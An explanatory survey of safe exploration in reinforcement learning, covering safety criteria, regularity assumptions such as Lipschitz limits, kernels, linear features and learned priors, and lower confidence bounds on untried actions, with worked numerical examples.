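# Generalising to untried actions for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

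## Why untried actions are a problem, and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and observing the results. At each step the agent is in a state s. For a program that flies a model helicopter, the state might consist of position, speed and tilt. The agent chooses an action a, such as a movement of the controls. It then receives a reward r, a number that measures how good the immediate result was, and moves to a new state, which depends on the action and usually also on chance. The agent's policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

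Reward concerns a single step, while the agent's goal is a high total over many steps. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over chance, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knew Q for the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state. The simplest case, called a bandit problem after the slot machine, has a single state, and no action affects what comes later. Q is then the average reward of each action.

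The agent does not know Q at the start, so it has to explore by taking actions that do not look best on current information in order to improve that information. One common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε. Another, R-max, treats every action the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, observes that neither method attempts to avoid danger. This matters little in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a lower score, but it matters much more for a robot helicopter that can hit the ground. Safe exploration means learning by acting while meeting a stated safety requirement throughout the learning, not only at its end.

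### What it costs to try everything

The most direct way to store Q is a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. An entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. For example, a machine with two dials of 50 positions each has 2,500 settings. Filling the table takes at least 2,500 trials, because a reading at position (10, 10) changes nothing in the entry for (10, 11). If 200 of the settings damage the machine, the agent will damage it at least 200 times, because it learns that a setting is harmful only by trying it. Noisy readings require more trials, since one reading is not enough to estimate an average reliably. Additional states also require more trials. If the machine can be hot, warm or cold, the table has 7,500 entries.

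*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once, and shows how badly this can go when losses are unbounded. In its model, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts, for a reward that is at most one but may be arbitrarily negative. If situations far from familiar ones are common enough, there are reward functions for which any algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret (the reward lost compared with the best choices). A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concerns agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment they face. Such agents must "try everything" infinitely often. Unless they can get near-maximal reward forever, they eventually make every conceivable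 event either happen or become inaccessible, including their own destruction.

This is tolerable in most of learning theory, which assumes that mistakes are recoverable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lists the forms of this assumption in reinforcement learning: either no action has irreversible effects, or somebody resets the agent at the start of each episode. Neither holds when a mistake damages a machine.

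### Estimating instead of trying

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that the output of the two-dial machine follows a quadratic surface in the dial positions x and y:

f(x,y) = w₁x² + w₂y² + w₃xy + w₄x + w₅y + w₆

There are six unknown numbers here, so six well-placed trials without noise determine the value of all 2,500 settings. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same six terms for a simulated gas turbine, with the fuel level and the humming of the combustion chamber in place of the dials. They fitted the terms locally to past data to predict the lowest reward that would follow an action, even one the agent had not yet taken, if a cautious controller then took over. Neural networks have far more parameters and can fit far more flexible shapes,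 but one trial still shifts their estimates for many untried settings.

Fitting a surface reduces the number of trials but does not make them safe, because the surface gives a value for every setting, even where it is wrong. If the machine has a resonance at one pair of positions, a quadratic surface will smooth over it and predict an ordinary output there. To avoid harmful trials, the agent needs both an estimate and a limit on its error, and no amount of data can provide that limit without an assumption about f.

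### Why no method is safe without prior knowledge

Let f now measure safety, with h as the lowest acceptable value, and suppose the agent has tried 2,499 of the 2,500 settings without noise and found them all safe. If f may jump anywhere, the readings fit both a function that is above h at the last setting and one that is below it. The agent has the same data in both cases, so it will act the same way in both. Either it never tries the last setting, or it tries it and does harm in the case where f is below h. The same argument applies when the agent has no data, so it can't guarantee that its first trial is safe either.

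An agent that can learn only by trying actions directly cannot tell whether an untried one leads to "paradise or disaster", as Plaut and colleagues put it. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that, in the control of linear systems, no first action is safe for all possible dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "ill-posed".

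In every method, the agent therefore starts with two pieces of knowledge that did not come from its own trials. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) states both. The first is a seed set of actions already known to be safe, where the agent can begin. The second is a regularity assumption, which limits how the unknown function f can vary, so that data on one action give information about others. A simple version is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. Suppose a seed setting has f = 8, the safety threshold is h = 5 and L is 1 per dial position. Then the agent can know that every setting within three positions of the seed is safe before trying any of them. At four positions, f could be as low as 4, so the agent can no longer be sure. The agent needs both the seed and L, because L alone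 limits only the differences between values, and repeating the seed setting without L gives no information about its neighbours.

When actions have later effects, the seed is usually a policy. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy that stays within the safety limit by some margin under every model of the environment consistent with prior knowledge.

Even a seed and a regularity assumption together may certify nothing useful. Liaw and Plaut prove this for the choice between acting and abstaining. In their example, acting pays off in the most familiar situation, which they place at the origin, and the reward for acting is Lipschitz with constant L. Suppose every situation the agent meets is at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. The agent's knowledge is consistent both with a reward of 1 everywhere and with a reward that falls from 1 at the origin to 1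 − LT at distance T. Abstaining gives no information about which is true. No algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, and the sensible course is never to act. The assumptions are true in this example, and the only problem is that the seed is too far from the situations the agent meets.

A human supervisor helps, but the agent still needs the regularity assumption because it has to judge when to ask. Plaut and colleagues let the agent query a mentor and assume that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as good in the current one. Even then, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their guarantee also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class simple enough to learn.

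Since its early days, research on safe exploration has combined a safe starting point with some notion of similarity. Hans and colleagues (2008) used a learned safety function and a backup policy that leads the system back to a known safe area. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defined safety as the ability to return home, and allowed uncertainty about different states to be correlated so that the agent could learn about a state and action before visiting them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first published in 2012) started with a safe but mediocre policy and added small random disturbances to its actions. The agent stored its past cases, treated any state too far from all of them as unknown, and returned control to the original policy there. Sui and colleagues (2015) proved that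 their bandit algorithm, SafeOpt, stays above a safety threshold with high probability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the problems it discusses, and called for test environments in which catastrophes follow enough of a pattern for an agent to foresee them.

### Four requirements

The meaning of "safe" varies across these papers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven formulations that constrain a policy while it maximises reward, and shows that some are special cases of others. Most work on untried actions uses one of four requirements.

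A threshold applies to each action separately. If xₜ is the action in trial t, then

f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t.

Sui and colleagues use this form for patients with spinal cord injuries, where the agent chooses patterns of electrical stimulation, none of which may be painful. The requirement applies to each trial, so a good trial cannot make up for a bad one. It concerns the true value f(xₜ), not the agent's noisy reading, and the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all trials are safe. Limits on a drug dose, an example in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), take the same form.

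A cost budget applies to a whole episode, one run of the task from start to reset. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the reward a separate cost c(s,a), and the policy πₙ that the agent follows in episode n must satisfy

J(πₙ) = E[c(s₀,a₀) + c(s₁,a₁) + …] ≤ d for every n,

where J is the expected total cost and d the budget. The E deserves attention. A policy that costs nothing in 99 episodes out of 100 and 50 in the remaining one has an expected cost of 0.5, so it satisfies a budget of 1. Where one such episode is unacceptable, designers can demand that the total stay within budget with probability one. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn that stricter demand into a limit on each step: the agent keeps track of what remains of the budget, and no single cost may exceed the remainder.

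The baseline requirement comes from business. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while its revenue stays above a fixed level at all times, not just at some later date. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, compare the agent with the policy already in use. If the agent takes actions a₁, a₂, … and the baseline policy would have taken b₁, b₂, …, with r as the expected reward, then

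r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)[r(b₁) + … + r(bₜ)] for every t.

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. If good rounds put the agent above the required minimum, it can use the surplus to experiment. Papers differ on whether the limit applies to received or expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards actually received, so bad luck counts against the agent. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) uses expected rewards, as Kazerouni and colleagues do, and lets the agent fall short by a fixed amount, called a reserve.

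The ability to return concerns what the agent can still do after its actions. Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that somebody recalls the agent at an unpredictable moment. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

P(the agent gets back to its home state by following πᵣ after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. A helicopter that follows such a policy can land safely with probability δ whenever the experiment stops. Here δ is the probability of success and should be close to one, whereas Sui and colleagues use δ for the probability of failure, which should be close to zero. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines two requirements: it applies a threshold to states and actions, and it requires that the agent be able to recover.

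### One sequence, different verdicts

Suppose the usual setting of the two-dial machine has an expected reward of 10 per trial, and an agent makes five trials in one episode. The threshold on expected reward is h = 5. Each trial below this threshold has a cost of 1, and the cost budget for the episode is d = 1. The company accepts a loss of 20 per cent against the usual setting, so α = 0.2. The example is deterministic to keep the arithmetic simple.

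| Trial | Expected reward | Total so far | Required total (80% of baseline) | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 39 | 32 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 50 | 40 | 1 |

The sequence is unsafe under the threshold criterion because trial 3 falls below 5, whatever happens afterwards. It is safe under the cost budget, with a total cost of exactly 1. It also meets the baseline requirement in every round, though only just in the third.

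Small changes reverse some of these results. With α = 0.1, the required total after three trials is 27, and the agent breaks the baseline requirement even though its final total equals the baseline's, at 50. With the original α, the agent also breaks it if the bad trial comes first, because it has no credit yet and its total of 4 is below the required 8. The order of trials doesn't affect whether the agent meets the threshold and budget requirements. Five trials with a reward of 6 each would meet both of those but break the baseline requirement on the first trial. So a method proven to meet one requirement may not help a user who needs another, and claims that an algorithm is "safe" are hard to compare unless the formula is stated.

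None of the columns covers the ability to return, since the example assumes that the machine is the same after every trial. When this is false, an action can earn a good reward and still make damage unavoidable, as the turbine simulation of Hans and colleagues shows. In each step the agent can lower the fuel level by 0.05, keep it or raise it. The humming then becomes roughly twice the new fuel level times the old humming, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. Rewards below −1 stand for damage. Entering a state with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 4 earns a reward of about 3, well above that threshold. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 7.2 and then to 12.2, and the reward drops to 1.3 and then to −2.9. Every other choice over those two steps ends with a lower reward. A threshold on immediate reward would therefore have allowed the action that led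 to this state, even though the agent could not avoid damage afterwards.

The appropriate safety requirement depends on the harm. Later revenue can replace lost revenue, so a baseline or a budget is reasonable in that case, but a patient's injury calls for a limit on every action. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter requirements usually lower the reward the agent can reach.

The words "for every t" and "for every n" in the formulas matter as much as the quantities. Many algorithms are designed to meet their constraint only after learning has finished, and they may break it any number of times before then. Among the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for an expected cost budget, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training. For a fixed limit at every step, seven of the eight they list have one. The cost budget of Vignola and colleagues applies to every episode, including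 the earliest, when the agent has only its prior knowledge.

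## Choosing what tried and untried actions have in common

An agent needs a seed set and a regularity assumption before its first trial. The seed set usually comes from existing practice, such as the doses doctors already prescribe or the normal setting of a machine. The regularity assumption is a choice, and a Lipschitz constant over dial positions is only one option. This choice determines which untried actions a trial gives information about, and how much somebody has to know before the first trial.

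### Limits on how fast safety can change

The Lipschitz limit is |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x,x′) for every pair of actions, where d is a distance. One noise-free trial at x therefore guarantees that the value of every other action x′ is at least f(x) − L·d(x,x′). In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) assume that the limit holds for a given distance and a known value of L.

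The choice of distance d matters as much as L. Suppose the seed setting (10, 10) on the two-dial machine has a value of 8, the threshold is 5 and L = 1. If d is the larger of the two differences in position, the setting (12, 12) is at distance 2, so its value is at least 6 and the agent may try it. If d is the sum of the differences, the same setting is at distance 4, so its value could be as low as 4 and the agent may not try it. The first distance certifies more settings as safe because it makes the stronger assumption that f changes less when both dials move together.

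A Lipschitz limit suits quantities whose rate of change an engineer can bound using physics. It requires no knowledge of the shape of f, but it makes poor use of data. If twenty trials along the second dial all return 8, the floor still drops to 7 at the next untried position of that dial.

A kernel lets the agent use such regularities. It is a function k(x,x′) that expresses how strongly the designer expects the values of two actions to agree. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

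k(x,x′) = ν·exp(−(‖x − x′‖/l)²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the actions. The variance ν reflects how widely the values of f range, and the lengthscale l sets how far apart two actions can be and still resemble each other. With ν = 1 and l = 5 dial positions, k is 0.96 for settings one position apart, 0.37 for settings five apart and almost zero for settings fifteen apart. A Gaussian process combines the kernel with the data to give every setting a predicted value and a standard deviation, from which the agent can compute a lower confidence bound. The standard deviation is small near tried settings and grows with distance until it returns to its level before any trial.

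The designer has to supply the kernel, its parameters and the noise level. A proof of safety also needs an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the kernel. With the kernel above, a function that equals 1 at two neighbouring settings can have a norm as low as 1.01. A function that drops from 1 to −1 between the same two settings has a norm of at least 7.1, so an upper limit of 5 rules out a drop of that size. Fiedler and colleagues consider this limit very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. They propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety guarantee relies on the Lipschitz constant instead.

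Kernels are the usual choice in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that use a statistical model to find the best input to an unknown function in few trials. Engineers have used safe versions of these methods to tune controllers and adjust deep brain stimulation.

### Features instead of positions

Both assumptions treat nearby actions as similar, which fails where safety changes suddenly. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, give the example of driving, where the safety of a position changes steeply with nearby vehicles and pedestrians. They study an agent that moves between states and must keep a safety value g(s), between 0 and 1, above a threshold at every step. In this setting, an untried action is a step into a state the agent has not visited.

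Suppose the safety threshold is 0.1 and, somewhere on a grid, a cell with safety 1 borders a cell with safety 0. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least 1 per cell. The guaranteed lower bound on safety one step from the safest possible cell is therefore at most 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent can never leave its seed set. With a smaller constant the agent could move, but the Lipschitz assumption would be false between those two cells, where the harm is. Choosing a kernel's lengthscale involves the same dilemma.

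Wachi and colleagues replace position with features, which are measurable properties of an action or a state. In the simplest version f is linear in d features:

f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x)

The quadratic surface for the two-dial machine has this form, with features x², y², xy, x, y and the constant 1. Once trials have determined the coefficients θ, they hold for every action, however far it is from the tried ones. This is the main advantage of linear features, but it requires trials that vary all of them. If the agent has kept the second dial at 10 in every trial, it has learned nothing about the effect of moving that dial, even by one position.

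In Wachi and colleagues' method, the features come from sensors. The agent gets a noisy reading of g only for the state it is in, but it observes the features of every state within sensor range. It fits the coefficients to the states it has visited, applies them to the states it can see, and computes a lower bound on g for each. It may enter a state only if this bound is above the threshold and a safe path leads there and back. States outside sensor range get a lower bound of zero, so the agent must see a state before entering it.

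Two neighbouring cells can now get very different predictions if one contains an obstacle, and two distant cells with the same features get the same prediction. The model also passes the weighted sum of features through an increasing function. If this function is S-shaped, a small change in the distance to an obstacle can change the prediction from safe to unsafe.

The method still requires a lot of prior knowledge. The features must determine safety, the designer must know the form of the increasing function, and the agent must start in states known to be safe. The lower bound is valid only once the data cover all features well enough. The agent can get this coverage from some initial data or by staying inside a large seed set for a while. Under these assumptions, every step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

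In their first experiment, Wachi and colleagues gave each cell of a 25 × 25 grid five random features and generated its safety from a linear model, so the assumption of linearity was true by construction. The agent started with ten samples and could observe the features of a 7 × 7 area in front of it. An agent that moved at random took 49.0 unsafe actions on average, one that used the linear model but ignored safety took 3.4, and the proposed method took none. Two Gaussian process methods, one using position and the other using features, also took none. The one that used features reached a near-optimal policy, but the paper does not list the one that used position among the methods that did. This is unsurprising, because the features were random and so the safety of one cell gave no information about the safety of its neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that assuming smoothness over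 position can be useless, but not that it is dangerous. A wider field of view made the proposed method learn faster, and the method could handle grids of 150 × 150 cells, on which the Gaussian process methods did not finish in reasonable time.

The second experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal without entering hazards. The features were distances to the goal and the hazards. Starting from 40 samples, the agent took no unsafe action, whereas three constrained deep reinforcement learning methods made mistakes while learning. Distance to a hazard nearly defines safety in this task, so the experiment was an easy test of the features. If the sensors had missed one kind of hazard, such as ice on a road, the model would have predicted the usual level of safety there. The paper describes the algorithm as far from practical for real applications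 with continuous states and actions.

### Actions made of separate parts

Sometimes the useful structure is in how an action is put together. Consider a treatment with ten possible doses and ten possible timings, which make 100 joint actions. If dose and timing have separate effects that add up, the value of dose i at timing j is

f(i,j) = uᵢ + vⱼ.

There are ten numbers u and ten numbers v. Adding 1 to every u and subtracting 1 from every v leaves f unchanged, however, so only 19 parameters are free. Without noise, 19 trials are enough to determine them: all ten doses at the first timing, and then the other nine timings at the first dose. The remaining 81 values follow from

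f(i,j) = f(i,1) + f(1,j) − f(1,1).

Suppose the first dose at the first timing has a safety value of 8, the sixth dose at the first timing has 7, and the first dose at the fourth timing has 6.5. The sixth dose at the fourth timing must have 7 + 6.5 − 8 = 5.5. With a threshold of 5, the agent can give this treatment safely even though nobody has tried it. The gap between the number of joint actions and the number of parameters grows with the number of factors. A third factor with ten levels raises the number of joint actions to 1,000 but the number of parameters only to 28.

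Additivity lets the agent generalise to new combinations of levels it has already used, but not to new levels. A dose that no patient has received has its own parameter u, and trials of other doses give no information about it. The agent therefore needs a further assumption, such as a Lipschitz limit on each factor, to make the 19 trials safely.

The assumption fails when the parts interact. If the drug is much stronger at the fourth timing, the true value of the combination above could be 3. This error would not show up in the 19 trials, because an additive model with 19 free parameters fits any 19 readings in that pattern exactly. Only testing a new combination can expose it, so it makes sense to begin with those whose predicted value is far above the threshold. Designers can also allow some interactions, but this adds parameters. If every pair among three factors may interact, the number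 of parameters rises from 28 to 271, still well below 1,000.

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used separable actions to make large problems manageable. Some methods write each action as a binary code and learn a value for each bit, and others split the actions of Atari games into their main categories. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a neural network separate branches for the different dimensions of an action, with some shared parameters. The binary methods need a person to design the code, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes this as difficult to do properly.

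### Actions without natural coordinates

Unlike doses and dial positions, which are numbers, videos in a catalogue or tools in a box have no obvious distance between them. An action embedding gives each action a vector, ideally so that actions with similar effects have nearby vectors.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues assume that the designer supplies these vectors. Their policy, Wolpertinger, uses a neural network called the actor to map the current state to a point in the vector space. This point usually doesn't correspond to a real action, so a search finds the k real actions nearest to it. A second network, the critic, estimates Q for each of these k actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Because the critic receives the action's vector as input, it can also evaluate actions the agent has never taken.

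The method found optimal policies in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart by choosing among one million levels of force. Levels of force have a natural order, which makes the embedding almost perfect. In a simulated recommender system with 13,138 items, the agent failed to learn when it took only the nearest item (k = 1). Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that two actions can be close together in the embedding even though one has a much lower long-term value in certain states. Considering 5 or 10 per cent of the items worked about as well as considering all of them.

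They also analyse a simplified case in which each of k nearby candidate actions is independently bad with probability p. The probability that all k are bad is pᵏ, which is one in 100,000 for p = 0.1 and k = 5. This is reassuring for reward, but much less so for safety. The calculation assumes that the agent picks the candidate with the highest true value, but the critic only has estimates. It can reject a harmful candidate only if its estimate for that action is already low, and the agent still needs to find out whether this holds for untried actions.

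Where no vectors are available, an agent can learn them from the effects of its actions. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. One part of the model turns the two states into a vector, and another part uses the vector to predict which action caused the transition. Training minimises the prediction error:

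−E[ln P(action | state, next state)]

Actions that change the state in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Learning these vectors requires no rewards. The policy then learns to choose vectors, and the second part of the model converts each choice into an action, so what the agent learns from one action carries over to actions with similar vectors.

Chandak and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent moves by switching 12 actuators on or off, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 actions. Switching on two opposite actuators produces little movement, and the learned embeddings of such combinations were near the centre. A standard method got worse as the number of actuators rose from 4 to 12, while the version with embeddings performed about equally well at every number. Embeddings also raised the total reward up to twofold in a task recommending from 1,498 tutorials and up to threefold in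 one recommending from 1,843 software tools.

The source of the transitions is a problem for safe exploration, because the algorithm starts by sampling a few trajectories from a random policy, which will take harmful actions if there are any. Past records can replace the random policy, but an action missing from them gets no meaningful vector. If the recorded state doesn't include damage, the transitions may also fail to distinguish two actions that move the agent in the same way but differ in the damage they do.

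Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, obtain vectors for actions that the agent has never taken in its task by first observing each action outside the task. In CREATE, a physics puzzle with 2,111 tools, the agent places tools to steer a ball to a goal. The researchers observe each tool by recording the paths of test balls that hit it from various directions and at various speeds. A neural network compresses these paths into a single vector for the tool. The policy scores each available tool from its vector and the current state, and is more likely to choose higher-scoring tools. During training, the agent gets a different random selection of tools in each episode, so it can't rely on just a few.

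The trained agent could use new tools immediately, while in one task an agent learning from scratch with those tools needed about three million steps to do as well. Success fell gradually as the new tools became less like those in training. It fell further when Jain and colleagues tested the agent on entirely new classes of tools, for instance training with trampolines and cannons and testing with fans and conveyor belts, but the agent still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles. Some failures came from a wrong vector, such as when the agent misjudged which way a belt moved.

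Observing an action in a harmless setting before using it where mistakes matter is also a good idea for safety. But all three embedding methods were designed to increase reward, and none has a safety guarantee. They don't restrict what the agent may do while it learns or give a lower bound on the value of an untried action. To get such a bound, a designer would have to add a Lipschitz limit or a kernel over the vectors and justify the claim that safety varies smoothly with them.

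Actions with similar vectors may not be similarly useful. Jain and colleagues also tested policies that picked the new action nearest to a preferred vector, and these generalised poorly because distance between vectors did not match usefulness in the task. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that some sets of actions are naturally discrete, and that a continuous space imposes relations on them that may not exist.

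*Breaking the Grid* (2026), a more recent paper on large action sets, still uses the 2015 design, Wolpertinger, as a point of comparison. As before, Wolpertinger finds the nearest actions by straight-line distance, and a critic chooses the one with the highest estimated Q. It could therefore choose a harmful action whose value is overestimated.

### Priors learned from related tasks

A designer who knows little about the current task may have data from similar ones. For example, an engineer tuning a robot's controller may have records of earlier sessions with the same robot under other conditions. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses such data to choose the prior of a Gaussian process, meaning the mean and kernel it starts with. If the kernel's lengthscale is too long or its variance too small, the model is overconfident and the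 agent may try harmful settings. If the lengthscale is too short or the variance too large, the agent is safe but needs many trials to make progress. Engineers often set these values by trial and error, which is a poor method when a bad choice can cause damage.

Rothfuss and colleagues judge each pair of lengthscale and variance by its calibration and sharpness. For good calibration, a 90 per cent confidence interval should contain at least 90 per cent of new readings. If it contains only 86 out of 100, the model is overconfident. They check this by fitting the model to the first t readings of each earlier task and testing it on the rest, for every t and 20 confidence levels between 0.8 and 1. They also measure sharpness, the average standard deviation of the predictions, because very wide intervals are well calibrated but useless. They pick the pair with the smallest average standard deviation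 among those that pass the calibration test.

Each evaluation requires many model fits, so they shorten the search. Both measures rise with the variance and fall with the lengthscale, so if one pair fails the calibration test, every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance also fails, and the search can skip them. For the lengthscale's effect on calibration, this is a rule of thumb that holds in almost all cases.

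The next step is to learn a more informative prior, in which neural networks produce both the average and the kernel. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) found in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that existing methods for learning such priors often gave grossly overconfident predictions. They therefore penalise the learned prior for departing from a plain Gaussian process, and the 2022 method does the same. Where the earlier tasks offer too little data, the model behaves like the plain process, so the lengthscale and variance of that process must be right first. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors let safe Bayesian optimisation find good settings in fewer trials without loss of safety.

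All of this assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The calibration test averages over past tasks, so its result may not hold for a robot with a new kind of fault. If the past data come from safe sessions, they also contain few or no readings from the harmful region, so a prior can pass the test and still be wrong about how steeply safety falls beyond the threshold.

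Recent methods learn from past tasks in more flexible ways. *None To Optima in Few Shots* (2025) compares several that aim to find a good setting within a few trials. Some learn a model of the function, using either a Gaussian process with a learned kernel or a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Others, such as OptFormer, learn from the whole sequence of trials in earlier searches. Methods that learn more from earlier tasks need more records of them. OptFormer could not be tested on the paper's drug discovery tasks because it needs long records of past searches, which did not exist for those tasks.

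### Matching the structure to the task

Designers can combine these structures. For example, they can put a kernel on sensor features, as one of the comparison methods of Wachi and colleagues does, or a Lipschitz limit on each part of a separable action. A combination fails if any of its assumptions is false, so designers should add only assumptions they can defend for the task.

| Structure | Prior knowledge needed | Typical use | Main way of failing |
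|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz limit | A distance and an upper limit L on the rate of change | Physical settings with a known maximum rate of change | L is too small at a sudden change, or so large that the agent can certify nothing |
| Kernel | Form of the kernel, lengthscale, variance and noise level; for a proof, a limit on the RKHS norm | Tuning a few continuous settings in few trials | The lengthscale is too long, so the model is overconfident |
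| Linear features | Features that determine safety and the form of the relation | Robots whose sensors can detect hazards from a distance | A relevant feature is missing |
| Separable actions | A division into parts whose effects add up | Combinations such as dose and timing | The parts interact |
| Learned action embedding | Recorded transitions, or observations of each action outside the task | Large catalogues of items or tools, for reward | Actions with similar vectors differ in safety |
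| Prior from related tasks | Data from several representative tasks | Repeated tuning of similar machines | The new task differs from the earlier ones, and the model is overconfident |

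## Bounding the value of an action before trying it

Any of these structures lets the agent predict the value of an action it has never taken. Suppose it predicts a safety value of 6 for two untried settings of the two-dial machine, and the threshold is 5. One setting lies among twenty tried ones, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.2. The other lies far from every trial, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 3. If errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the true value is below 5 is less than one in a million for the near setting and 37 per cent for the remote one. A rule that uses only the prediction would treat both settings alike. It would also favour overestimates, because the highest of many predictions is often too high.

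The agent therefore subtracts a margin from the prediction and compares the result with the threshold. In most methods the lower confidence bound of an action x is

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x),

where μ(x) is the prediction, σ(x) its standard deviation and β the width multiplier. The agent may take x only if ℓ(x) ≥ h. With β = 3, the bound is 5.4 at the near setting and −3 at the remote one, so the agent may try only the near one. The rule will refuse many harmless actions, and the agent accepts this to avoid the harmful ones.

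### A bound from a Lipschitz constant

If a tried action x has a value of at least ℓ(x), the Lipschitz limit implies that every other action x′ has a value of at least ℓ(x) − L·d(x,x′). The agent may therefore take x′ if this bound is no lower than the threshold h, which is true when d(x,x′) is at most (ℓ(x) − h)/L. For example, if ℓ(x) = 5, h = 2 and L = 1.5, the agent may take any action within a distance of (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2 from x.

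The lower bound on the tried action's value has to allow for noise. In LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues assume that the noise never exceeds a known size E, so a reading of y means the true value is at least y − E. With E = 0.4, a reading of 5.4 gives the lower bound of 5 used above. If the noise could reach 1.9, the same reading would give a lower bound of only 3.5, and the agent could certify actions only up to distance 1. The guarantee is certain if L and E are correct. Sui and colleagues instead take ℓ(x) from a Gaussian process and then subtract L·d(x,x′). Their guarantee holds only with high probability, but the agent can raise ℓ(x) by averaging repeated trials.

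### A bound from linear features

Suppose now that the value of an action is f(x) = θᵀx, where x is its vector of features and θ the vector of unknown coefficients. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, collect the features of all t trials in a data matrix

V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₜxₜᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, the regularisation, which ensures that V has an inverse. With readings y₁, …, yₜ, the estimate of the coefficients is θ̂ = V⁻¹(x₁y₁ + … + xₜyₜ). The lower confidence bound of any action, tried or untried, is

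ℓ(x) = θ̂ᵀx − β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The square root is the norm of the feature vector under the inverse data matrix. It comes from a confidence region for θ, an ellipsoid centred on θ̂ that is narrow in directions with a lot of data and long in directions with little. The lower bound is the smallest value that any θ in the ellipsoid gives to x.

As an example, suppose the agent has tried the actions (1,0) and (0,1) 25 times each. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates are 2 and 0.8. If λ is negligible, V has 25 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere. For the untried action (1,1), the calculation is as follows:

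- The estimate is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8.
- The norm is √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.283.
- With β = 3, the margin is 0.85 and the lower bound is about 1.95.

The untried action has a higher lower bound than either tried action, since the bounds for those are 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 at (1,0) and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at (0,1). A Lipschitz limit could not have shown that the untried action's bound is higher. If the estimates are correct, f has a slope of 2.15 in its steepest direction, so L must be at least 2.15. Even with L = 2.15, the guaranteed value at distance 1 from (1,0) would be 1.4 − 2.15 = −0.75.

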